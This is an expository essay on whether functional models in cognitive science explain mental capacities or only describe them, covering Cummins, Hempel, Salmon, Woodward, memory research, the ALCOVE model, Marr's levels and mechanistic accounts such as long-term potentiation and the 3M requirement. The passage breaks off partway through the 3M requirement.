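# Functional and mechanistic models in cognitive science, and whether functional models explain

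## What it means for a model to explain a mental capacity

Much of the work in cognitive science consists of building models of mental abilities, such as perception, memory, reasoning and speech. Many of these models divide an ability into simpler abilities without specifying which parts of the brain carry them out. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a model explains the ability or only describes it. The answer affects when psychologists can consider their work finished and how much they need from neuroscience.

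Recalling what one had for lunch is an ordinary mental capacity. Someone who has watched a colleague eat a cheese sandwich every weekday for a year can predict what she will say when a friend asks on Thursday evening what she had for lunch. The prediction will nearly always be right, but it is based on her diet, not her memory, and would be the same if she had forgotten the meal and were guessing from habit. A psychologist could describe recall itself by testing a few hundred people after an hour, a day and a week and fitting a curve to the share of correct answers. The curve would not show why accuracy falls at that rate. To say how recall comes about, one has to say how a person takes in the event, what remains of it during the afternoon, and how the question brings it back.

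### Capacities, phenomena and models

A capacity is something a system can do. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, treats capacities as a complex kind of disposition. Salt, for example, has the disposition to dissolve in water, which means that, other things being equal, it would dissolve if someone put it in water. A full statement of a capacity likewise gives a triggering condition and what the system then does. This is easy to state for adding and multiplying but very hard for understanding Chinese, and Cummins regards specifying a capacity as a substantial piece of research in its own right. He argues that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language, planning, and working out what other people are thinking.

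Experimental journals, however, mostly report what psychologists call effects, which are regular patterns in behaviour. In the McGurk effect, a person who watches a mouth form one consonant while a different one is played tends to hear something like the consonant the mouth appears to make. Cummins regards many effects as by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity. He gives the example of two machines that can multiply. One uses the method of partial products that children learn at school, and the other adds the same number repeatedly. The adding machine takes about twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N, while the time the school method takes goes up in steps with the number of digits. These timings are not the reason to build a theory of multiplication, but they are good evidence about which method a machine is using.

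The phenomenon to be explained is usually a system's exercise of some capacity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation distinguishes two questions about a capacity, using the example of episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life). The first is how children develop this kind of memory. A good answer would cite the growth of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, as well as the way parents and children interact. The second is how a person who already has the capacity encodes an event, which requires describing what happens in that person as she does so. Functional and mechanistic models both address how an existing capacity works, and the dispute between their defenders is about that question.

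In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf (2011) takes a model to be a representation of some aspect of the world whose components can be related in some way to real entities, processes and structures. It may be a set of sentences, a diagram, a set of equations or a computer program. Not every model in psychology is a candidate for explaining a capacity. In a discussion under his Brains Blog post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf distinguishes data models, which summarise a body of results statistically, from cognitive models, which represent the systems and processes of the mind. The forgetting curve in the lunch example is a data model. A diagram with separate boxes for encoding, storage and retrieval is a cognitive model, which is the kind the argument is about.

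### Explanation by laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature. For some time afterward, this gave most philosophers of science a test for whether a model of a mental capacity explained it. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

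Hempel and Oppenheim sorted the sentences of this account into two groups. Some state particular conditions: the tube is glass, mercury partly fills it, the water is hot. The others state general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will fall and then rise. The pattern is:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)  
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)  
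Therefore E (the description of what happened)

They set four requirements. E must follow deductively from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must fail without them. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment. And the premises must be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. Otherwise an explanation could be correct in one decade and stop being correct in the next as new findings came in, whereas people ordinarily say that such an explanation was wrong all along. Philosophers call this the covering-law or deductive-nomological account ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law).

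On this account, a prediction has exactly the same form as an explanation, and the only difference is whether someone produces the argument before or after the event. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted this, and held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises could have been used to predict the event. They thought the account also held for psychology, where researchers explain the behaviour of animals and people by laws of learning or conditioning, even if those laws are less precise than the laws of physics. Hempel later extended the account to statistical laws that make an outcome highly probable. If the forgetting curve were such a law, then the curve and the fact that a week had passed would together explain why somebody could no longer say what she had eaten.

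Objections accumulated from the late 1950s. Wesley Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the subject, collects the counterexamples that became standard. The best known concerns a barometer. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. If the reading has just dropped sharply, it follows that there will be a storm, and this argument has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required. But the reading does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions in the region cause both.

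Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example raises a related difficulty. From the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the shadow, and this seems to explain the shadow well. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the pole's height. Salmon also described a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so one can deduce that he won't become pregnant, although the pills have nothing to do with it.

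Some philosophers kept the requirement that explanations be deduced from laws and looked for a further condition to add. Cummins instead concluded that no law explains in the required sense, because laws only describe what happens. He points out that nobody would explain why a listener heard a certain consonant by appealing to the McGurk effect: "That just is the McGurk effect." The barometer and flagpole examples do not establish so strong a conclusion, but they do show that a valid deduction from a true law is not enough for an explanation.

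### Explanation by causes

The natural diagnosis is that the failed explanations do not cite causes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and his allies thought the notion of a cause needed analysis as much as the notion of an explanation, and they did not want to define one obscure notion by another. Anyone who wanted to replace laws with causes therefore had to say what causation is.

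Salmon first tried to define relevance statistically. On his 1971 view, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a population A if it changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). This makes the man's pills irrelevant, since his chance of pregnancy is zero whether he takes them or not. But the view can't identify causes in general, because different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of probabilities. If air pressure drives both the barometer and the storm, the reading and the storm are correlated, and the correlation disappears once one takes the pressure into account. The same would be true if the barometer's reading changed the pressure and the pressure then brought the storm.

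By 1984 Salmon had given up the purely statistical approach for what he called the causal mechanical model. The model is based on causal processes, which are physical processes that can carry a mark along with them. A scuffed baseball, for example, is still scuffed when it reaches the catcher. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if someone distorts its edge at one point, the distortion does not travel on with the shadow unless someone keeps renewing it. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both come away changed, as when two cars collide and dent each other. To explain an event is to trace the processes and interactions that led up to it, which Salmon called the etiological side of explanation, or to describe those that make up the event, which he called the constitutive side. The barometer does not explain the storm because no causal process runs from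 the instrument to the storm.

This account works best for collisions. It also makes it hard to tell which features of a process matter. A billiard ball with blue chalk on it carries both the chalk and its momentum into a collision, but only the momentum affects where the other ball goes.

James Woodward's 2003 account deals with relevance directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this view if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an idealised experiment that alters C and can affect E only through C. Someone who has an explanation can therefore answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions.

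The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the density of charge along the wire, r is the distance from it and ε₀ is a constant. One can derive this formula from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the distribution of the charge. One can also use the law to work out what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. Painting the wire would not change the field, so its colour is not part of the explanation. The barometer's reading fails to explain the weather for the same reason, since pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather.

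In the lunch example, we could ask whether she would still remember the meal if she had been reading her email while she ate, if she had eaten the same thing all week, or if she had an injury to the hippocampus. In his survey *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Mark Povich notes that both supporters and critics of mechanistic explanation count the ability to answer such questions and the ability to control the phenomenon as marks of a good explanation. Weiskopf would separate these two abilities. For example, physicists can explain why a disc of gas around a black hole behaves like a viscous fluid and say how it would behave in other conditions, even though nobody can control it.

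So the two sides share a standard, at least in outline. It does not settle their disagreement, because a model can be useful for answering one kind of what-if question and useless for another. Some of these questions are about the conditions of the task, such as a longer delay or a distraction, and others are about damage or changes to the parts that carry out the task.

### How the dispute arose

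Much of the case for psychology as an independent science came from functionalism. This view in the philosophy of mind holds that the kind of mental state something is depends on its causes, the other states it leads to and the behaviour that results, regardless of what it is made of. If functionalism is right, physically different systems could have the same mental organisation, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor based an argument about the sciences on this possibility.

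Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) argues against the idea that every science must ultimately reduce to physics. Reduction in his sense requires further laws that pair each kind of thing in the higher science, such as a kind of psychological state, with a kind of thing in the lower one. His main example is money. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each payment is a physical event, and an economic law about payments holds for all of them, but it would be an astonishing accident if they shared a physical description that figured in any law of physics. Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position. He wrote that it was "entirely possible" that nervous systems reach one psychological end by many neurological means. In that case, the attempt to pair neural structures with psychological functions would fail.

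He was careful to call this an empirical bet rather than a proof. Elliott Sober is among those who have criticised the argument, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999). Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that psychology need not reduce to neurology, not what a psychological explanation looks like.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) disagreed with Hempel and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had both assumed that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. On their view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. But an artificial pump also circulates blood, so one cannot deduce the presence of a heart from the fact that blood circulates, and what the heart does is not what causes it to be there. Cummins argued that the heart's function instead helps explain the circulation of blood in the animal. His 1983 book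 *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* applied this idea to psychology under the name of functional analysis, which explains a capacity in terms of simpler capacities organised as if in a flow chart. Cummins argued there that philosophers had failed to see how psychologists really explain things because they were still attached to the covering-law account.

Meanwhile, another group had taken up Salmon's approach. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson in 1993, Stuart Glennan in 1996, and Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver in 2000 published the works that began what is now called the new mechanism. By a mechanism they meant a set of parts whose organised operations together produce a phenomenon. Like Salmon, the new mechanists rejected the covering-law account, partly because the life sciences contain few laws, and several of them shared his interest in what a phenomenon consists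 of as well as what causes it. But they took their examples from cells and nervous systems, whereas Salmon had mostly used things like billiard balls. Some of them soon applied the idea to psychology.

That brought them to the subject Cummins had written about, and the dispute became open around 2010 and 2011. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps for neuroscience to fill. Weiskopf argued the same year that cognitive models are in general not models of mechanisms but can still explain perfectly well. The exchange continued in the comments on The Brains Blog. Weiskopf's post emphasized that psychological models don't specify where things are in space, and Piccinini replied that many mechanistic models leave out spatial relations too. Another commenter wondered whether the two camps were partly arguing about the word "mechanistic".

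Mechanists claim that a functional model explains a capacity only to the extent that it describes, even incompletely, the real parts that produce the capacity, what those parts do and how they are organised. Their opponents claim that a functional model can be a complete explanation if it correctly describes the system's functional organisation and lets us answer the relevant what-if questions, even if no one ever matches its elements to parts of the brain.

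## Functional models: dividing a capacity into simpler ones

In 1975 Cummins gave the standard account of how dividing a capacity into simpler ones can explain it. He contrasted two ways of explaining a disposition. One is to bring it under a law that holds for things in general, much as the covering-law account requires. The other is to analyse it into several other dispositions, of the same thing or of its components, and to show that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original. Cummins thought psychology perhaps relied on this kind of analysis more than any other science.

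### Cummins's functional analysis

The organisation of the simpler capacities matters as much as the capacities themselves. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning only that someone could write it down as a program or a flow chart. An assembly line can produce cars because the people and machines at each point can do one task, such as fitting a door, and because they do these tasks in a certain order. Here each simple capacity belongs to a different component. Someone who knows nothing about baking can make a cake by following a recipe if she can measure, stir and set an oven, but these capacities all belong to the cook as a whole rather than to her parts.

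Long multiplication is like the recipe. To multiply 27 by 32 on paper, a person works out 27 × 2 = 54 and 27 × 30 = 810 and adds them to get 864. This involves simpler steps, such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1 in the tens column. Cummins points out that, as far as anyone knows, her components do not have the capacities to do these steps. He therefore distinguishes functional analysis, which divides a capacity, from componential analysis, which divides the system that has it.

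A functional analysis can be true and nearly worthless. Every organ in the circulatory system makes a noise, and together these noises make up the throbbing sound of a living mammal. One could analyse the body's capacity to make this sound into each organ's capacity to make its own noise. But the organs' noises are the same kind of thing as the whole sound, and how they fit together matters very little. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, when they differ from it in kind, and when the program that connects them is complex. He found computers so promising for psychology because a suitable program can produce the capacity to solve a logic problem from much simpler and very different capacities, such as storing ones and zeros.

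An analysis can be interesting in this way and still be false of real people. Cummins therefore required independent evidence for each simpler capacity. In Weiskopf's example, a psychologist who explains a child's ability to divide by her abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add needs separate evidence that the child can do those things. Cummins, the philosopher who did most to promote functional analysis, also thought that a complete theory needed more than a flow chart. He held that the analysis must end in capacities we can explain by examining the system itself. Otherwise, he wrote, there is no reason to think that we have analysed the capacity as it exists in that system.

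### Three forms of functional analysis

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) use the term "functional analysis" for three kinds of account. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* gives examples of each.

A task analysis divides a capacity of the whole system into other capacities of the whole system, as the recipe does. Weiskopf describes a more psychological example from Cummins's 1983 book. An afterimage seen against a wall seems to shrink as the viewer walks towards the wall. Cummins analyses this into the abilities to tell whether an object is in view, to determine the size of its image on the retina and its distance, and to compute its apparent size from the two. For a given retinal image, a nearer object must be smaller. The afterimage always covers the same patch of retina, so its computed size falls as the wall gets closer.

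A box-and-arrow model divides a system into components, but it identifies each component only by what it does. A model of face recognition might have one box for storing representations of familiar faces and another for comparing them with the face in view, with arrows showing the flow of information between the boxes. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* allows for such models by distinguishing a system's functional composition from its material composition.

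An analysis by internal states appeals to states such as beliefs and desires. For example, a woman waves because she wants to greet her friend Yosra and believes that Yosra will see her. *The Distinctness Question* objects that this explains an action, not a capacity. Her beliefs and desires change from moment to moment, but she is always able to wave, so they cannot by themselves explain that ability. The objection seems right about waving. It also leaves task analyses and box-and-arrow models as the two forms that matter most for explaining capacities.

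Weiskopf takes the flow chart in a task analysis to show which capacities depend logically on which others, not the order of events in the person. But Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reports that most philosophers of psychology now read it causally, as a network of events in which the system exercises its simpler capacities. The causal reading is riskier because it has consequences for how long the whole process takes and what happens when one step fails.

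### How psychologists divided memory

The model of human memory is probably the best-known box-and-arrow model that grew by repeated division. *Ecological Mechanistic Research and Modelling* (Wilson, 2022) uses its history to illustrate functional modelling, but does not endorse the result. The history starts with the observation that people can respond to things that are no longer present, such as yesterday's lunch, and the model at that point is a single box labelled "memory".

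Psychologists first divided memory by time. People can remember only about seven things from the last minute or so, but there is no obvious limit to how much they can remember from further back. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed a short-term store and a long-term store. In their model, information from the senses enters the short-term store, where a person can keep it available by repeating it to herself, and some of it then passes into the long-term store.

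Some of the strongest evidence that there is more than one memory store, rather than a single store in which recent memories are fresher, came from patients with brain damage. Henry Molaison (H.M.) could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat epilepsy. In 1966 David Drachman and Jacob Arbit read him strings of digits to repeat. After each correct answer they made the next string one digit longer, and after an error they gave the same string again. People without brain damage made their first errors at about eight digits and, with repetition, got as far as 20. H.M. could hold six digits for a few seconds, which is normal, but repetition did not help him reach seven, even after 25 attempts at the same string.

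Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the opposite pattern around 1970. Their patient K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was roughly normal. Psychologists call a pair of cases like this a double dissociation, since each capacity can fail while the other survives. Such a pair is hard to explain with a single memory store. K.F.'s case was also a problem for Atkinson and Shiffrin's model, because if information reaches the long-term store through the short-term one, he should have had trouble with both.

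Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked what people use the short-term store for. If it is a single small workspace that people need for both reasoning and remembering digits, filling it with digits should make reasoning almost impossible. In a dual-task experiment from this line of research, people repeated up to eight digits while judging whether sentences such as "A follows B" correctly described a pair of letters such as BA. With eight digits, about as many as most people can hold, they took roughly 50 per cent longer to answer, but their error rate stayed at around 5 per cent. The slower answers and steady accuracy suggest that the two tasks share some mental resources but not all.

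In 1974 Baddeley and Hitch replaced the short-term store with what they called working memory. It has one component for speech-based information, another for visual information, and a "central executive" that coordinates them. Baddeley added a fourth component, the episodic buffer, in 2000, though Wilson thinks the evidence for it is still limited.

Psychologists also divided long-term memory. In 1972 Endel Tulving separated episodic memory, such as remembering a particular lunch, from semantic memory, such as knowing that cheese comes from milk. People can put both into words, and psychologists group them as explicit memory. Implicit memory covers whatever else from the past affects what a person does, including skills, and Wilson counts at least four kinds. H.M. provided evidence for this division too. In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that he had learned to trace a star while seeing his hand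 only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

These arguments use evidence from patients with brain damage, but they don't depend on where the damage was. Drachman and Arbit's results would support the same division even if nobody had known which tissue the surgeons removed. The boxes stand for things people can do, and psychologists tell them apart by the conditions under which people succeed and fail.

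### ALCOVE: a functional model with equations

Most of these memory models are diagrams, but a functional model can also be precise enough to run on a computer. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a network that models how people learn to sort things into categories. Its first layer has a node for each dimension on which things differ, such as size or colour. The middle layer has a node for every training example, or exemplar, and the last layer has a node for each category. A new item activates each exemplar node according to how similar the two are. For dimensions that people can attend to separately, the equation is:

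aⱼ = exp(−c × Σᵢ αᵢ |hⱼᵢ − xᵢ|)

Here aⱼ is the activation of exemplar j, xᵢ is the new item's value on dimension i, hⱼᵢ is the exemplar's value on that dimension, and αᵢ is the attention weight on that dimension. The sum is a distance in which differences on more heavily attended dimensions count more, and c determines how steeply activation falls with distance. Suppose c is 1 and the new item differs from a stored exemplar only in size, by one unit. If the attention weight on size is 1, the exemplar's activation is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the weight falls to 0.1, the activation rises to about 0.90, and the model treats the item and the exemplar as nearly identical.

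Each exemplar node then passes activation to the category nodes. Category k receives Σⱼ wₖⱼaⱼ, where wₖⱼ is the strength of its connection with exemplar j. The more active a category is compared with the other categories, the more likely the model is to choose it. After each trial, a learning rule compares the output with the correct answer and changes the connection strengths and attention weights to reduce the error. Researchers who fit the model to human data can adjust only four numbers: the constant c, a second constant that governs how activation turns into choices, a learning rate for the connections, and a learning rate for attention.

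In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) tested ALCOVE on six problems that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised in 1961. In each problem, the learner has to sort eight figures into two groups of four. The figures differ in shape, size and the type of line inside them. One dimension decides the answer in the easiest problem, and two dimensions decide it in the next. For example, squares with solid lines and triangles with dotted lines might go together, whatever their size. Three further problems have a rule about one dimension with exceptions, so all three dimensions matter to some extent. In the hardest problem, the learner more or less has to memorise the groups.

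The 120 students in the study learned two problems each and found out after every answer whether it was right. They finished a problem after at least 32 correct answers in a row. This took 44 trials on average for the one-dimension problem, 85 for the two-dimension problem, between 121 and 134 for the three with exceptions, and more than 190 for the hardest. Many models in which people simply generalise from similar examples wrongly predict that the two-dimension problem will be harder than the ones with exceptions. ALCOVE can shift attention away from size, which makes the two-dimension problem easier. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to the learning curves. All four captured important features of the data, and ALCOVE fit best overall.

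Unlike a task analysis, ALCOVE has components, and its layers follow the order of events in the person. Weiskopf still counts it as a functional model. An attention weight represents an effect of attention on categorising, and that effect need not occur in any one place in the brain. Kruschke also does not identify an exemplar node with any cell or region.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register. At the computational level, one describes what it does, which is to add, and why addition is appropriate for working out a bill. For instance, the order in which a customer puts down her shopping should not affect the total, and the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*,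 quotes Marr's phrase for this level, "what the device does and why". At the level of representation and algorithm, one describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. At the implementation level, one describes the physical parts that carry out the steps, which might be gears in an old machine and circuits in a new one.

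Functional models belong mainly at Marr's level of representation and algorithm. ALCOVE fits there easily. The working memory model fits more loosely, because it leaves most of the steps unspecified. A computational description does not divide the capacity into anything simpler, though one could call it functional because it also leaves out physical parts. Cummins equates Marr's computational problem with specifying the capacity a theory has to explain. Cummins's two multiplying machines have the same computational description but different algorithms. A model at the implementation level identifies real parts, so it is not purely functional.

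Marr's scheme suggests that researchers should settle what a system computes before asking how it does so. Cummins doubts that they always can. Good chess players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days, so no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess. In practice, the only way to specify a function for playing chess is to write a program that computes it. The description of the capacity then depends on the program proposed to explain it.

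### What functional models achieve

A good functional model makes predictions, sometimes about things that nobody has yet observed. ALCOVE can stretch or shrink its space along a single dimension but not along a diagonal that combines two. It therefore has more trouble with categories that a diagonal boundary separates, and so do people. Kruschke also ran the model on a set of items that mostly followed a simple rule, with two exceptions that came up four times as often as the rest. The model did better on the exceptions at first and on the rule-following items later. He had no human results for this arrangement, so an experiment could have contradicted the prediction.

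Neuroscientists also learn from functional models what they need to explain. If the model had only one box labelled "memory", they would look for one mechanism. Because psychologists have divided memory into different kinds, neuroscientists have to explain why people can hold only a few digits at a time when long-term memory has no obvious limit, and how H.M. could acquire a skill without remembering any of the practice. Weiskopf observes that psychologists usually make a provisional analysis of a capacity first and then look for structures that fit it, because the anatomy of the brain gives little indication of its psychological organisation.

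Finally, functional models rule out some mechanisms. If ALCOVE describes attention correctly, a mechanism that always weighs size and shape the same way cannot account for how people learn categories. Whatever keeps digits in mind must be able to fail, as it did in K.F., without stopping long-term learning. These limits are fairly loose, and Wilson points out that functional models cannot distinguish between proposed mechanisms that fit the behaviour equally well. A functional model also depends on dividing the capacity correctly. If "implicit memory" is just a label for whatever people cannot put into words, researchers looking for its mechanism may find several unrelated ones.

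## Mechanistic models: parts, operations and organisation

A mechanistic model is one whose elements represent the real parts of a mechanism, the operations those parts perform, and their organisation. How much this definition excludes depends on what counts as a mechanism and as a real part of one.

### Two definitions of a mechanism

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing condition. Entities are things such as molecules and cells. Activities are what entities do to bring about change, such as binding, pushing or diffusing. Both are necessary, because an entity causes something only by doing something. Penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia through its activities. When a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each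 arrow must stand for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap.

In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of" its parts, their operations and their organisation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). Their "operations" are roughly what Machamer and colleagues call activities. In 2010 they added that a mechanism's functioning shows in how the properties of its parts and operations change over time. The psychologists Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka use this later version in their blog post *Mechanisms and Models of Mechanisms* (2016).

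The definition with a start and a finish suits a chain of events, such as one nerve cell signalling to another. It fits a mechanism that runs in a loop, like the body's daily clock, less well. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition covers loops, but it requires a function, and some mechanisms, such as the greenhouse effect, have none. Stuart Glennan and others have therefore adopted a minimal definition, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for a phenomenon. This definition requires neither function nor regularity, so something that works only once can count as a mechanism.

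A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and what belongs to it depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. The noise a heart valve makes helps to explain the body's throbbing sound, but not how blood circulates. Machamer and colleagues limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology. They suspected that their analysis might also apply to cognition but left the question open.

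### Long-term potentiation

Mechanists often use the example of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells. Neuroscientists study it as a mechanism of learning and memory. It takes several forms, and Povich describes the one that depends on NMDA receptors.

A narrow gap separates the sending cell from the receiving cell. The sending cell releases a chemical called glutamate each time it fires an action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal. The receiving cell has two kinds of glutamate receptor, AMPA and NMDA. The table lists the steps from the release of glutamate to the addition of AMPA receptors.

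| Step | Parts | Operation | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending cell, glutamate | The cell releases glutamate, which diffuses across the gap | The two cells are close enough for glutamate to reach the receptors |
| 2 | Glutamate, NMDA receptors | Glutamate binds to the receptors, which change shape and expose a channel | The channel leads through the receiving cell's membrane |
| 3 | Magnesium ion | The ion blocks the channel | The ion stays in the channel as long as the receiving cell is inactive |
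| 4 | AMPA receptors, magnesium ion | Frequent action potentials stimulate the AMPA receptors, the voltage across the membrane changes, and the magnesium ion leaves | The voltage has to change while the NMDA channel is open |
| 5 | Calcium ions | Calcium diffuses into the receiving cell | Calcium can enter only after steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Calcium ions, AMPA receptors | Rising calcium sets off a long series of reactions that produces more AMPA receptors | The new receptors respond to the same sending cell, so its signals now have a larger effect |

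Because of the magnesium ion, calcium enters only when glutamate and activity in the receiving cell occur together, so the connection gets stronger only then. The model therefore shows what would happen if the parts were changed. Without magnesium in the channel, glutamate would let calcium in even while the receiving cell was inactive. If a drug blocked the NMDA receptors, the cells could still signal through the AMPA receptors, but the connection would not get stronger in this way.

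Long-term potentiation explains how one connection between cells changes. It is at most one operation in the much larger mechanism by which a woman remembers her lunch. Mechanists say that the operation is at a lower level than the mechanism, but they don't use "level" as Marr did. For them, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is one of the other's working parts, as an NMDA receptor is a working part of the connection between two cells. Marr's three levels are three ways of describing the same system, such as a cash register.

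### Mechanisms and aggregates

Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate. An aggregate property is the sum of the properties of the parts, and rearranging the parts doesn't change it. Povich's example is the concentration of a fluid. Stirring a glass of salt water moves every particle without changing how salty the water is. But moving the receptors to the wrong cell would stop long-term potentiation.

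The boundary isn't always sharp. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, points out that a fluid's flow results from interactions among its molecules, yet swapping the molecules around doesn't affect the flow. Swapping ion channels for neurotransmitters, however, would stop one nerve cell from signalling to another. Individual glutamate molecules are also interchangeable, but the nerve cells depend on parts of several kinds, each in its own place. Whether the fluid counts as a mechanism depends on how broadly one defines the term.

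### When a part belongs to a mechanism

A nerve cell contains many things that are irrelevant to a given phenomenon. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, describes two kinds of experiment for identifying the relevant ones. His example is the action potential, which depends on sodium channels in the cell's membrane. In one experiment, researchers block these channels with the poison tetrodotoxin, and the cell stops producing action potentials. In the other, they inject current to make the cell fire and observe that the channels conduct sodium differently.

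*Explaining the Brain* (Craver, 2007) proposes that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies inside the system, if changing what the part does changes the phenomenon, and if changing the phenomenon changes what the part does. Craver calls this two-way relationship mutual manipulability. The test is meant to exclude side effects. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the increase would not stop her from performing it, so Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

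A persistent objection to the test concerns its reliance on Woodward's notion of an intervention, which may affect the outcome only through the one thing it changes. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that this notion does not fit the relation between a whole and its parts. An action potential consists of what the channels, the ions and the membrane do. Injected current changes the voltage, the voltage opens the channels, and their opening is part of the action potential, so the current does not first produce an action potential that then opens the channels. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that, under the test, either no part ever belongs to a mechanism or belonging to one is a form of causation. Mechanists want to avoid both results. They reject the second because they take causes and effects to be separate things,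 and a part is not separate from its whole.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded by treating a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. A part belongs to the mechanism if its activity comes causally between the two. For recall, the input could be the question about lunch and the output the answer. Researchers would check whether blocking a group of cells changed the answer, whether stimulating those cells produced it, and whether they were active in the same way when a person answered normally.

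Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that describing a mechanism then becomes just one way of citing causes. They also point out that a part can fail the new test and still belong to the mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich themselves give the example of the kidneys. Removing one does not upset the concentration of the blood plasma, because the other compensates, but both belong to the mechanism that controls it. This second problem matters more for research. Passing the test is good evidence that a group of cells helps to produce recall, whatever philosophers decide about causation, but failing it is much weaker evidence that the cells play no role, since other cells might have taken over.

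### When a part is real

Experiments like these presuppose that the part exists. The existence of ion channels was still in doubt in the 1960s. The biophysicist Bertil Hille recalled that, at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about the mechanism. Craver uses the history of how channels became accepted to illustrate four signs that a part is real.

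A real part has a stable set of properties that occur together. For ion channels, for example, biochemists worked out the sequence and shape of the proteins, the substances that act on them and how they respond to voltage. Researchers can also detect a real part by several independent methods. They have purified ion channels, crystallised and X-rayed them, seen them through an electron microscope and recorded from single channels. Any one of these methods might mislead, but they are unlikely to all mislead in the same way.

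Researchers can also use a real part to change something else, as when they alter sodium channels to change the voltage across the membrane. Finally, the part must be plausible in the circumstances. A channel that formed only under contrived laboratory conditions could not explain what a healthy cell does. Craver does not think there is a clear point at which the evidence becomes sufficient. He adds that a real part must still be relevant to the phenomenon, which the two kinds of experiment test.

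It is hard to start looking for these signs in the exemplar nodes of ALCOVE, the model of category learning, because Kruschke does not say what in a brain would be an exemplar node. But Povich, following Piccinini and Craver, counts any set of structural properties as a part if researchers can detect it robustly, so an exemplar spread over thousands of cells could qualify.

### The 3M requirement

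David Kaplan and Craver turned these ideas into a condition on models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They call it the model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M, requirement. It concerns successful explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, and it has two clauses:

(a) The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.

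(b) The (possibly mathematical) dependencies among these variables in the model correspond to (possibly quantifiable) causal relations among the mechanism's components.

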